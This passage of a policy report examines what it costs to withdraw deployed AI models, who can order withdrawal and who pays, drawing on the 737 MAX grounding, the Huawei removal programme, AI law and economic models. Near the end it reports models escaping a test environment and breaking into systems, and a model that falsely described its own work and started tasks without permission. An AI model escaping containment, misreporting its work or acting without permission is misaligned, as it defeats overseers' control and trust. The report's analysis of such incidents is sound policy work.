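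The review also found faults beyond MCAS. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found that a chip failure in a flight computer could also push the nose down, and that pilots might not react quickly enough. Boeing then redesigned the software so that the aircraft's two flight computers checked each other. This change was much larger than the original correction and needed its own tests. The FAA also required Boeing to separate some wiring.

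Boeing had sold the 737 MAX partly on the promise that pilots of older 737s wouldn't need simulator training. In January 2020, it recommended the training after all, and airlines had to find time on a limited number of simulators.

The FAA had let Boeing's employees do much of the original certification, and critics blamed this for the failure to catch the fault. The agency could hardly accept Boeing's assurances again. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Brazil also carried out their own reviews instead of simply following the FAA. Certification flights did not take place until mid-2020. Airlines then had to install the software, change the wiring and make a test flight with each aircraft before it could carry passengers.

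In January 2020, Boeing put the expected cost at $18.6 billion:

| Part of Boeing's estimate | Cost |
|---|---|
| Compensation to airlines and other customers | $8.3 billion |
| Higher cost of building the aircraft | $6.3 billion |
| Costs of halting and slowing production | About $4 billion |

The $8.3 billion covers part of the airlines' losses, so adding it to those losses would count that part twice. The estimate leaves out fines and passengers' losses from cancelled flights. From March 2020, the pandemic left airlines with far more aircraft than they could use, so the last eight months of the MAX grounding probably cost them much less than they would have in a normal year.

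The events of June 2019 are the most relevant part of this history for an AI model used in medicine or aviation. Once regulators stop trusting a product, they look for other faults, and each one they find can restart the work. A developer might take only a week to correct the fault that led to a suspension and still not know when the model will return.

### Removing Huawei and ZTE from rural networks

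The closest parallel to removing a distrusted AI supplier is the American "rip and replace" programme. Many small rural phone companies had bought equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap and worked well. The US government feared that China could use the equipment to spy on or disrupt communications, so in March 2020 Congress passed a law to pay the phone companies to remove it. As with the Pentagon's removal of Claude, many customers would have preferred to keep a product that worked.

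The cost estimate grew quickly. In September 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reported that phone companies expected removal and replacement to cost about $1.8 billion. Congress provided $1.9 billion that December. By early 2022, the companies had asked for about $5.6 billion, and in July the FCC put the reasonable cost at $4.98 billion.

The later figure was 2.7 times the first estimate partly because it covered more networks, after Congress opened the programme to companies with up to 10 million customers instead of 2 million. Some of the money also bought newer equipment that the companies would have needed eventually. But the companies had also underestimated the work, since many prepared their first figures before they had detailed plans or offers from suppliers.

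The budget was $3.08 billion short, so the FCC could promise each company only about 40% of its approved costs. A company that has replaced the equipment on 40% of its towers still has a distrusted network, and may have to make the old and new equipment work together. In 2024, the FCC's chairwoman told Congress that about 40% of the companies could not finish without more money, and some warned that they might have to shut down parts of their networks. Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, almost five years after the original law.

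Problems other than money also caused delays. The companies had to keep rural customers connected, including for emergency calls, so they often had to build the new network before switching off the old one. They competed for the same suppliers and qualified tower climbers, and bad weather shortened the working season. The rules gave each company one year to finish after its first payment, but the FCC repeatedly granted six-month extensions, and companies were still asking for them in 2025.

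### Physical work, certification and replacements

The cost and length of these removals depended on different obstacles.

| Case | Physical work | Approval needed | Replacement or fallback | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot recall | None | None before release | Updated software | About 90% of cars in under four months |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | None | California's, since November | Ordinary streets | 37 days for the first repair; the second is unfinished |
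| Cruise | None for the software | California's | Other taxis and public transport | The driverless service never returned |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Wiring changes and a test flight for each aircraft | The FAA's and foreign regulators' | Older aircraft | 20 months in the United States |
| Huawei and ZTE equipment | New equipment at each site | The FCC's, for plans and payments | Equipment and crews in short supply | More than five years |

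The amount of physical work explains much of the difference between the Autopilot recall and the Huawei programme, but not why Cruise never resumed its robotaxi service or why the 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. In both cases, the company had to regain a regulator's trust, which was harder than writing the first software fix.

A hosted AI model needs no tower crews, so replacing one should be much faster than replacing Huawei equipment. But hospitals and banks may need approval for a new model, as the Pentagon did. And if thousands of companies had to leave one supplier in the same month, they would compete for the remaining suppliers' computers and for engineers who know how to test a replacement, as the rural phone companies competed for crews.

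## Who can order a removal, and who pays for it?

An AI developer may have to obey several authorities, whereas an American car maker deals mainly with one national regulator when it recalls a vehicle. Most of the authorities that can act against an AI developer rely on laws written for other purposes. An order to remove a model doesn't normally require the developer to compensate its customers, so whoever depended on the model tends to bear most of the cost.

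| Power | Who can use it | What it covers | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | General-purpose models on the EU market | Requests for information, but apparently no removal |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | Access by foreign nationals | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| Orders to delete a model | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and possibly courts | Models trained on unlawfully obtained or used data | FTC cases since 2019 |
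| Data protection law | National authorities in Europe | Use of personal data | Italy's ban on ChatGPT, 2023 |
| Government purchasing law | US agencies | Their own systems and contracts | Claude at the Defense Department, 2026 |

### What the EU can order

The EU AI Act is the only law in the table that specifically provides for the recall of an AI model. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, distinguishes a recall from a withdrawal. A *recall* returns an AI system to its provider, takes it out of service or disables it once customers have it. A *withdrawal* stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. If a company had to withdraw a tool for writing medical notes, no more hospitals could buy it, but those that already had it could keep using it unless it was also recalled.

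This distinction is harder to apply to a hosted model. Customers can use it only while the developer keeps supplying it, so an order to stop supplying it could also cut off existing customers. Both definitions also refer to an AI *system*, such as a finished chatbot, while the Commission's power over developers concerns the underlying *model*. Amendments to the Act in 2026 left both definitions unchanged, according to the updated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. The Commission would therefore have to decide what recalling a model involves, including whether companies that built products on it must disable those products.

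The power itself is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, restrict its sale, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

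Christoph describes this power as the last of three steps. The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents and then evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Before it requests a measure, it can negotiate with the developer, make the developer's promises legally binding and close the case. A serious concern may therefore be more likely to end in an agreed restriction than in a recall. But the wording of Article 93 requires a prior evaluation only when the Commission asks a developer to reduce a systemic risk, so in an emergency the Commission might be able to request a recall without evaluating the model first.

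The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a journalist asked the Commission what it could do. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

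The Commission had not ordered a removal by late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to make full use of the Act, up to removing models from the market.

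The Commission may also face a legal obstacle. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company could argue that an unreleased model that escapes during testing is exempt. The argument would be weaker for a model that customers were already using.

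National authorities supervise most other AI systems. The Act's rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for systems such as those employers use to choose staff, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Once the rules apply, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks them will have to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it immediately, without waiting for an order.

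### An export licence that led to a shutdown

The United States has no general law that lets a regulator recall an AI model. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up federal oversight of advanced models, but Just Security notes that the oversight was voluntary. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to block foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which lets it require one company to obtain licences without first publishing a rule for everyone. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and a section of the export regulations that concerns foreign military intelligence. The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before sharing either model with any foreign national. It didn't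 order a shutdown, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't tell who was foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, concludes that developers and their customers now need to consider whether to check users' nationality.

It isn't clear that the letter was lawful. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States. But someone who uses a hosted model receives its answers, not its weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's Executive Power blog considers whether the answers could be the export, but objects that the letter named the models without identifying any controlled technology their answers would reveal. If the department was worried about answers users might get in future, it faced another problem, because it had previously said that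 potential access is not a release.

The essay also considers whether the department could instead have added the models to its list of controlled items. That would probably have taken longer and covered competitors' similar models too, making it harder to single out one company. No court appears to have ruled on the controls before the government lifted them.

### Orders to delete a model

The FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law, began ordering companies to delete models in 2019. The first such case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had misused data about Facebook users. Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains in *The Deletion Remedy* that the FTC makes companies delete the model too because a company that trains a model on unlawful data can delete the data and still profit from the model.

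The FTC's orders cover algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from unlawfully collected data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. Suppose a company trained a speech model on 10 million recordings, 100 of which it collected from children without permission. It would have to destroy the whole model, even if those 100 recordings made no difference to it.

Deletion could cost customers more than other removals because it may also take away the earlier versions they would fall back on. Those versions of the speech model were probably trained on the same recordings, and so was any version that a customer fine-tuned. If the order covered all of them, customers could not roll back, and the developer would have to train a new model without the 100 recordings.

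Wilf-Townsend thinks the FTC has so far used the remedy only where it was plausibly proportionate. As of 2025, no court had ruled on it. He worries about what will happen as private litigants start asking for deletion of much larger models. He proposes that courts consider how much the developer was at fault, whether a narrower remedy would work, and how much hardship deletion would cause, including to third parties. Under that test, if thousands of blameless businesses depended on a model, the hardship to them would count against deleting it.

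Copyright holders have also asked for deletion. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 and asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and destroy its pirated copies of their books. The settlement let it keep its models. This is one settlement, but it suggests the owner of a valuable model will pay a lot to keep it.

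### The shutdown capability California nearly required

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to prepare for a removal before training a model. The bill mainly covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

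Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have needed to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version under the developer's control. The bill didn't count copies that other people had downloaded, so developers of open-weight models could have met this requirement. The developer would also have had to describe in writing the conditions under which it would order a full shutdown.

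SB 1047 was unusual in accounting for the harm a shutdown can do. The bill required developers carrying out a shutdown to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which it defined as systems whose loss would severely damage security, the economy, or public health or safety. These provisions didn't specify how much disruption would justify leaving a dangerous model running. They also didn't require developers to find out which customers ran critical infrastructure, which developers may not know when other companies resell their models.

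California's later law, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they would respond to critical incidents, but it doesn't require a shutdown capability. Developers must also report such incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If it has committed to withdrawing a model under certain conditions, it could therefore be fined for not doing so, but it chooses those conditions. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires a developer to weigh the damage that a shutdown would cause.

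### Can a company switch off a model the military depends on?

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) aims at the opposite for models used in national security. It requires agencies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to disable an AI system on which military missions depend. The same clause covers preventing the system's use, degrading it, or materially modifying it without the government's knowledge and approval.

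This sentence doesn't make clear whether a company may disable a system if the government approves, or whether approval matters only for modifications. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) supports the first reading, because it describes all these actions as forbidden "without prior approval". The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* likewise concludes that a company could not pull a deployed model from military use on its own.

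The memorandum directs agencies, not companies. It will affect companies through contracts, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects agencies to turn its principles into contract requirements. If a company repeatedly acts against the policy, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows. An agency that can't do without the company can grant a waiver of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarizes the demand as no "kill switches", and the penalty as loss of a contract.

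A contract can forbid a developer from switching off a hosted model, but it can't easily remove the developer's ability to do so. To meet the memorandum's wording literally, the government would probably need its own copy of the weights on computers the developer doesn't control.

Suppose the developer learns on a Friday evening that a model sometimes swaps two digits in map coordinates. It can withdraw the model from civilian customers within minutes, but analysts planning military operations will keep using it until an official agrees to stop. In the meantime, someone could be killed because of a wrong coordinate.

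The official may still have a good reason to wait. If the analysts know about the fault, they can check every coordinate by hand, which may be safer than losing the model in the middle of an operation. Although the developer understands the fault better, the official knows more about what depends on the model. The memorandum still requires systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, but it moves the decision to remove one from the developer to the government. How well this works will depend on how quickly the developer can reach someone with the authority to approve a removal, and the memorandum sets no deadline for that.

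The clause could also affect routine changes, because retiring a model prevents people from using it and a new safety filter might count as a material modification. A developer that usually retires models after 60 days' notice might have to keep an old one running for the military long after its other customers have stopped using it.

The EU's AI Act will require developers to correct or withdraw faulty high-risk systems, but that requirement won't directly conflict with this clause because the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. A developer could still have to withdraw a product from European hospitals while an American agency kept using the same underlying model.

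### What the customer gets back

The electricity supplier in the earlier example needed 20 days to recover from losing its customer-service assistant. It lost $30,000 while staff filled in and spent $40,000 on switching. Suppose it bought the assistant from a software company for $6,000 a month, and the software company paid $2,000 of that to the model's developer.

The supplier can first ask for a *service credit*, a discount that many contracts offer when a service is unavailable for longer than promised. If the credit is 25% of the monthly fee, the supplier gets $1,500 back from the software company, which gets $500 back from the developer. Each credit is due only if the contract treats the removal as an outage. Many contracts let the seller suspend a service for legal or security reasons without owing anything, and cheaper plans often promise no particular level of service.

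The supplier could sue for the rest. Business software contracts commonly cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous year, which here would be $72,000. That cap would cover the whole $70,000, but the supplier will probably recover much less because such contracts usually exclude lost profits and indirect losses. If the contract allowed the software company to withdraw the feature, the withdrawal was not a breach and the company owes no damages. A clause excusing failures caused by government orders would have the same effect.

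The liability cap matters more to customers with larger losses. CrowdStrike's lawyer, for example, put the company's liability to Delta at less than 2% of the loss Delta claims. Courts often refuse to apply such caps in cases of gross negligence, which may be one reason Delta accuses CrowdStrike of it. It would be hard to accuse a developer of gross negligence for promptly withdrawing a dangerous model, although a customer might still blame the developer for releasing it.

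Insurance may not help much either. Traditional *business-interruption insurance* replaces income that a company loses when it can't operate, but usually only after physical damage such as a fire. Cyber insurance can cover a failure at a technology provider, though an insurer may argue that a deliberate withdrawal isn't a failure. Suppose the electricity supplier's policy covers the withdrawal but excludes the first day, the next $25,000 of losses and all switching costs. The electricity supplier lost $28,500 after the first day, so the insurer pays $3,500.

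| Who bears the cost | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $500 | 0.7% |
| Software company | $1,000 | 1.4% |
| Insurer | $3,500 | 5% |
| Electricity supplier | $65,000 | 93% |
| Total | $70,000 | 100% |

The developer decided on the removal but pays less than 1% of the supplier's loss, though it also loses its own sales. If the contracts permit the removal and the insurer refuses to pay, the supplier bears all $70,000. These numbers are invented, and a large customer might negotiate better terms. But the exact credit makes little difference, because even a credit for the full monthly price would cover less than a tenth of the supplier's loss.

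Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion. These clauses apply to *liability insurance*, which pays when someone else makes a claim against the policyholder. They would matter if households sued the electricity supplier over wrong advice from its assistant, but probably wouldn't affect the supplier's claim for its own lost income. The supplier could still be hurt indirectly if an exclusion left the software company uninsured and unable to afford damages.

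Product liability law mostly covers injury and property damage rather than the business losses a removal causes. The EU's new directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data caused by a defect, but not for a company's lost business. American courts also generally refuse product liability claims for purely financial losses. A patient harmed by a wrong dose in an AI-written note might have a claim, but a hospital that had to go back to typing its own notes after the removal would not. No rule like the one for American car recalls requires an AI developer to pay for rewriting its customers' prompts or testing a replacement.

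### Exit plans for banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial companies to plan how they would leave any technology supplier that supports a critical or important function. They must document the plan, test it sufficiently, and identify alternatives and a way to move their data.

DORA also requires the contract for such a service to include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing it. This works for an ordinary change of supplier or a planned retirement. A developer that has to withdraw a dangerous model overnight can't keep supplying it, although it might be able to offer an older model.

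These rules reach AI developers mostly through their customers. A developer that sells a hosted model directly to a bank for a critical task will probably have to accept DORA's contract terms. If the bank gets the model through a software company, the developer is only a subcontractor and the bank has less influence over the developer. European supervisors also oversee a few suppliers directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models banks can rent through listed clouds.

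If a supplier on the list doesn't deal with a serious risk, DORA also lets national regulators, as a last resort, make banks suspend their use of its service or end their contracts with it. A bank would then have to carry out its exit plan even if the service still worked.

British banks must also have exit plans for important outsourced services, including plans for a *stressed exit*, when a supplier fails or goes bankrupt. Since January 2025, UK regulators have been able to supervise suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. A year later, the Treasury had not designated any, and Parliament's Treasury Committee urged it to designate major AI and cloud companies.

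## Does a high cost of removal keep a dangerous system running?

A widely used AI model might stay in service with a fault that would have ended a less popular one. The argument runs as follows:

1. As more people build a model into their work, removing it costs more.
2. Whoever can order a removal has to weigh that cost, which is immediate and easy to see, against a harm that may never happen.
3. The evidence they need before they act therefore rises as the model spreads.

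The break-even rule supports this conclusion only if the cost of removal grows faster than the harm. In the earlier example without a substitute, removal cost $8 billion and had to lower the probability of $100 billion of harm by 8 percentage points to break even. Suppose the number of users grows fivefold and the cost of removal rises to $40 billion. If the model gives wrong doses, the harm probably grows with the number of users too, and the break-even point stays at 8 percentage points. If the fault lets one criminal group plan an attack, the harm is still $100 billion and the break-even point rises to 40 percentage points.

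Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that the risks from unintended failures rise as AI becomes embedded in essential infrastructure, so harm often grows with use. The cost of removal can still grow faster than the harm if companies dismiss the people who could have taken over the system's work.

The argument also holds only if decision-makers take the cost into account. In the electricity supplier's case, the developer paid less than 1% of the customer's loss. A developer that ignored its customers' losses might remove a model too readily, though it would still care about its own sales. A regulator doesn't bear these losses either, but it hears from the people who do.

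After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on a correction, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The cost of grounding the fleet may not have been the reason it kept flying, because the agency thought pilots who knew about the fault could handle it.

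### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the dilemma of control. People can prevent a technology from doing harm only if they know about the harm and can still change the technology, and he thought both conditions rarely hold at once. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time the harm is obvious, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*).

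Some of the difficulty is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that groups form around a technology they have an interest in keeping and obstruct attempts to control it. Such groups can form quickly. Two days after Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, more than 100 executives asked the government to lift its order.

The dilemma is less severe for a hosted model than for a road network or a power station, because the developer can change the model every week. But the developer doesn't control the software, habits and staffing decisions that customers have built around the model, and those account for most of the cost of removal.

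### Too big to fail

In banking, a similar problem can make the danger grow. A bank is *too big to fail* if its collapse would do so much damage that the government will rescue it. In 1984, American regulators rescued Continental Illinois, one of the country's ten largest banks, and protected even deposits above the insured limit. People who expect a rescue have less reason to check what a bank does with their money. They lend to it at lower interest rates, which lets it grow and take more risks.

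An AI developer could respond to the same incentive. If it expects nobody to dare withdraw a model that hospitals and banks depend on, it has less reason to spend money on safety and more reason to embed the model quickly. There is little direct evidence that developers think this way.

Regulators may be even more tempted to leave a faulty model running than to rescue a bank, because a rescue takes public money, which voters notice, and leaving a model running takes none. But a regulator can withdraw one model without bankrupting its developer, so it has choices that bank regulators lacked in 1984.

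### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists can put a value on being able to change a decision later. In a 1974 paper, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area, such as by damming a valley. If a government waits, it can still build the dam next year, but it can't restore the valley after building. Waiting therefore has an extra benefit, called *option value*, if the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

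Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that builds a factory gives up the chance to wait for better information. It should therefore build only if the expected return exceeds the cost by enough to make up for that lost chance.

Option value, which is a reason to deploy a model slowly, can also be a reason to remove one slowly. Dixit and Pindyck explain that a company may sensibly keep a loss-making factory open because closing and reopening it would be expensive and prices may recover. If removing a model is costly, a regulator may likewise do better to wait for a test result.

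Suppose a suspected fault in a model has a 10% chance of being real, and a real fault would eventually cause $100 billion of harm if the model stayed in use. Removing the model now costs $8 billion, which is less than the $10 billion of expected harm from never removing it. But a week of testing would show whether the fault is real. If a real fault has a 10% chance of causing the harm during that week, waiting adds $1 billion of expected harm. The regulator then pays for a removal only if the fault is real, for an expected $0.8 billion. Waiting therefore has a total expected cost of $1.8 billion, compared with $8 billion for removing the model now.

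If a real fault has an 80% chance of causing the harm during the week, waiting costs $8.8 billion and the regulator should act at once. Waiting therefore makes sense only if someone is running the test and the harm is unlikely to occur before the test ends. A suspension also weakens the case for waiting, because the developer can restore the model if the alarm proves false.

### How slowly should a risky technology spread?

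*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, sectors that haven't switched are safe, but some of those that have can't switch back, and they suffer damage from then on. A disaster becomes less likely with each year that passes without one.

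A planner who cares about the whole economy should switch a sector when:

> extra output this year > μ × λ × η × lasting loss if the sector is stuck

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is going to happen, and η is the probability that the sector can't switch back. The lasting loss includes the old technology's forgone output as well as the damage. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero, and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one.

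In the paper's numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors that have switched can't go back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The economy should take about 40 years to fully adopt the new one if it grows by 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%, because a faster-growing technology also does more damage when misused.

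In this model, making a technology easier to remove lets society use it sooner. The cost of removal enters through η, the share of sectors that get stuck. With 2.6% growth and the same formula, cutting η from 50% to 10% would bring full adoption forward from about year 43 to about year 22.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private companies adopt a new technology too fast if they bear only part of the damage. One remedy they consider is keeping it out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen.

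These results depend on numbers that nobody knows well. The 20% figure, for example, is double the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting their conclusions. The model also can't explain why a harmful technology stays in use, because it assumes that some sectors will be stuck with it.

### When faster adoption helps

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the optimal rate of adoption depends on this assumption. Laboratory tests can reveal some harms, but others appear only when many people use a system and change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short test but have wider effects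 later. If people learn only through use, and removal is easy, faster adoption reveals the harm sooner.

The following example has two years, like Gans's model, but adds a cost of removal. A company must decide what share of its customers, *x*, will get a new AI model in the first year. If all of them have it, they gain $10 billion a year. The model has a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does $40 billion of damage a year. The company can discover the harm only through use, with probability *x* in the first year. If it discovers the harm, it can remove the model. Otherwise, it gives the model to everyone in the second year.

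If *c* is the cost in billions of dollars of removing the model from every customer, the expected value over both years is:

> 2x + 8 − 6(1 − x) − 0.2cx²

The 2*x* is the first year's expected gain, and the 8 is the second year's expected gain from a harmless model. The 6(1 − *x*) is the expected loss from a harmful model that the company fails to notice, and the last term is the expected cost of removal. A larger *x* makes the company more likely to notice the harm but also makes removal more expensive. The best share is 20 ÷ *c*, capped at 100%.

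The table compares this with a company that learns from tests instead. The tests take a year and catch a harmful model half the time, regardless of how many customers use it.

| Cost of removing the model from everyone | Best first-year share if the company learns only through use | Best first-year share if it learns from tests | Response to harm discovered through use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 100% | 100% | Remove the model |
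| $25 billion | 80% | None | Remove the model |
| $40 billion | 67% | None | Keep it running for those who have it |

If removing the model is cheap, both companies should deploy it to everyone. If removal is expensive, the company that can learn from tests should wait for the results, and the company that can learn only from use should start with a smaller group of users.

If removal cost $40 billion, the company would keep running a model that it knew was harmful, because removal would save only one year's net loss of $30 billion. The formula no longer applies in this case, because the company bears the $30 billion loss instead of paying for removal, which makes 67% the best share. But this result depends on the example ending after two years. If the harm would otherwise continue for ten more years, removal would save $300 billion. A high one-off cost may justify delaying removal briefly,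 but it is a poor reason to let the harm continue for long.

Even a pessimist may want to deploy a model that is free to remove. If the probability of harm were 30%, the company would expect to lose $2 billion in the first year. It would then expect to gain $7 billion in the second, because it would keep the model only if it was harmless. On these numbers, deployment is worthwhile up to a probability of 40%. (The formula printed in Gans's January 2024 draft would put the limit at 67%, but it has a sign error, and the expected values in the same proof give 40%.)

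Gans's argument works best for harms that appear early and that society can survive, such as students learning less or customers getting bad advice. If the first clear sign of harm is a catastrophe, society can't learn about the harm through use without suffering the catastrophe. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends a compromise in which people run more small-scale experiments instead of pausing, so that they can find harms while they can still limit the damage.

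*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for learning both through use and through waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a regulator knows less than the company, and that the company can't scale the technology back once it has expanded. In their model, the regulator gets the best worst-case result by limiting how fast the technology can expand and adjusting the limit as it learns more. They also find that a regulator can lose the incentive to enforce some rules once the technology has grown, as happened with bank regulators.

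### Do the removals of 2026 refute the argument?

A high cost of removal may still protect a popular model from abrupt removal, although governments ordered such removals in 2026. Claude Fable 5 was only three days old and cheap to remove, so officials should have needed little evidence to order its removal. At the Pentagon, where Claude was deeply embedded, the government allowed six months for removal.

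Both cases fit the argument but don't confirm it. The Pentagon's dispute was about contract terms rather than a dangerous fault. A better test would be a serious fault in a model that many hospitals or banks had used for years.

A more serious objection is that removal costs much less if customers can move to a rival. In the earlier worked example, a substitute cut the total from $8 billion to $2.8 billion. Competition may mean that no single model is ever as hard to remove as a large bank.

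This protection depends on what makes the model dangerous. If only one model has the fault, customers can switch to another and the danger ends. But if every advanced model has the dangerous ability, withdrawing one barely helps, because criminals can switch too. Withdrawing all of them would help more but leave honest customers with no substitute. Regulators are most likely to leave a dangerous ability in circulation in this situation, because the only effective removal is very expensive.

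Demanding more evidence when a removal costs more can be reasonable. Suppose a regulator receives 20 credible warnings about different models, and one of them concerns a real fault that would cause $100 billion of harm. Removing the model after every warning would cost $56 billion in total if customers always had a substitute, and $160 billion if they never did. Acting on all 20 warnings is worthwhile only in the first case. In the second, the regulator needs a better way to tell real faults from false alarms. A high cost of removal leads to a bad decision when the regulator gives too little weight to the harm, or when it waits without trying to learn more.

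### What does it cost to stop before release?

A developer that stops a model before release avoids most of these costs. Customers keep the model they already have and don't need to rebuild any software, so they lose only the improvement. If the new model were worth $1 more per working day than the old one to each of 20 million people, a delay of 20 working days would cost them $400 million.

OpenAI stopped or delayed several models in 2026. In July, according to the Bulgarian news report *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* (Стандарт), some of its models escaped a test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on models it intended to release. Стандарт links the pause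 to the July incident, while *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) attributes it to risks that OpenAI had found in its next model, Astra. Both the incident and these risks may have contributed. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, with limits on what it would do in cybersecurity.

OpenAI then cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had failed safety tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The model wrote better than earlier ones and needed less help with long tasks. But it gave false accounts of what it had done more often than the previous version, and it sometimes started work without the user's permission, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений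 по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

The work on GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't entirely wasted, because OpenAI planned to train the same base further and use it for other GPT-6 models. InfoCity also reported that OpenAI had separately paused training of its most advanced models, which didn't affect GPT-6.1 Astra, but gave no date for the end of that pause. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has since resumed that training or released a model built on the GPT-6.1 base.

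OpenAI doesn't seem to have published what any of these decisions cost. The developer bears most of the cost of delaying a release, through later sales and computers that may stand idle, while its customers bear most of the cost of withdrawing a model after release. A developer may therefore find it cheaper to release a model it has doubts about and withdraw it later, even if its customers would lose far more that way. OpenAI chose to delay anyway, though it was under unusual scrutiny after the July incident.

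The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found faults without exposing the public to them, and this kind of learning is a reason to wait. But stopping before release doesn't prevent every harm. The main model in the July incident was an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release.

### When a model can't be separated from its network

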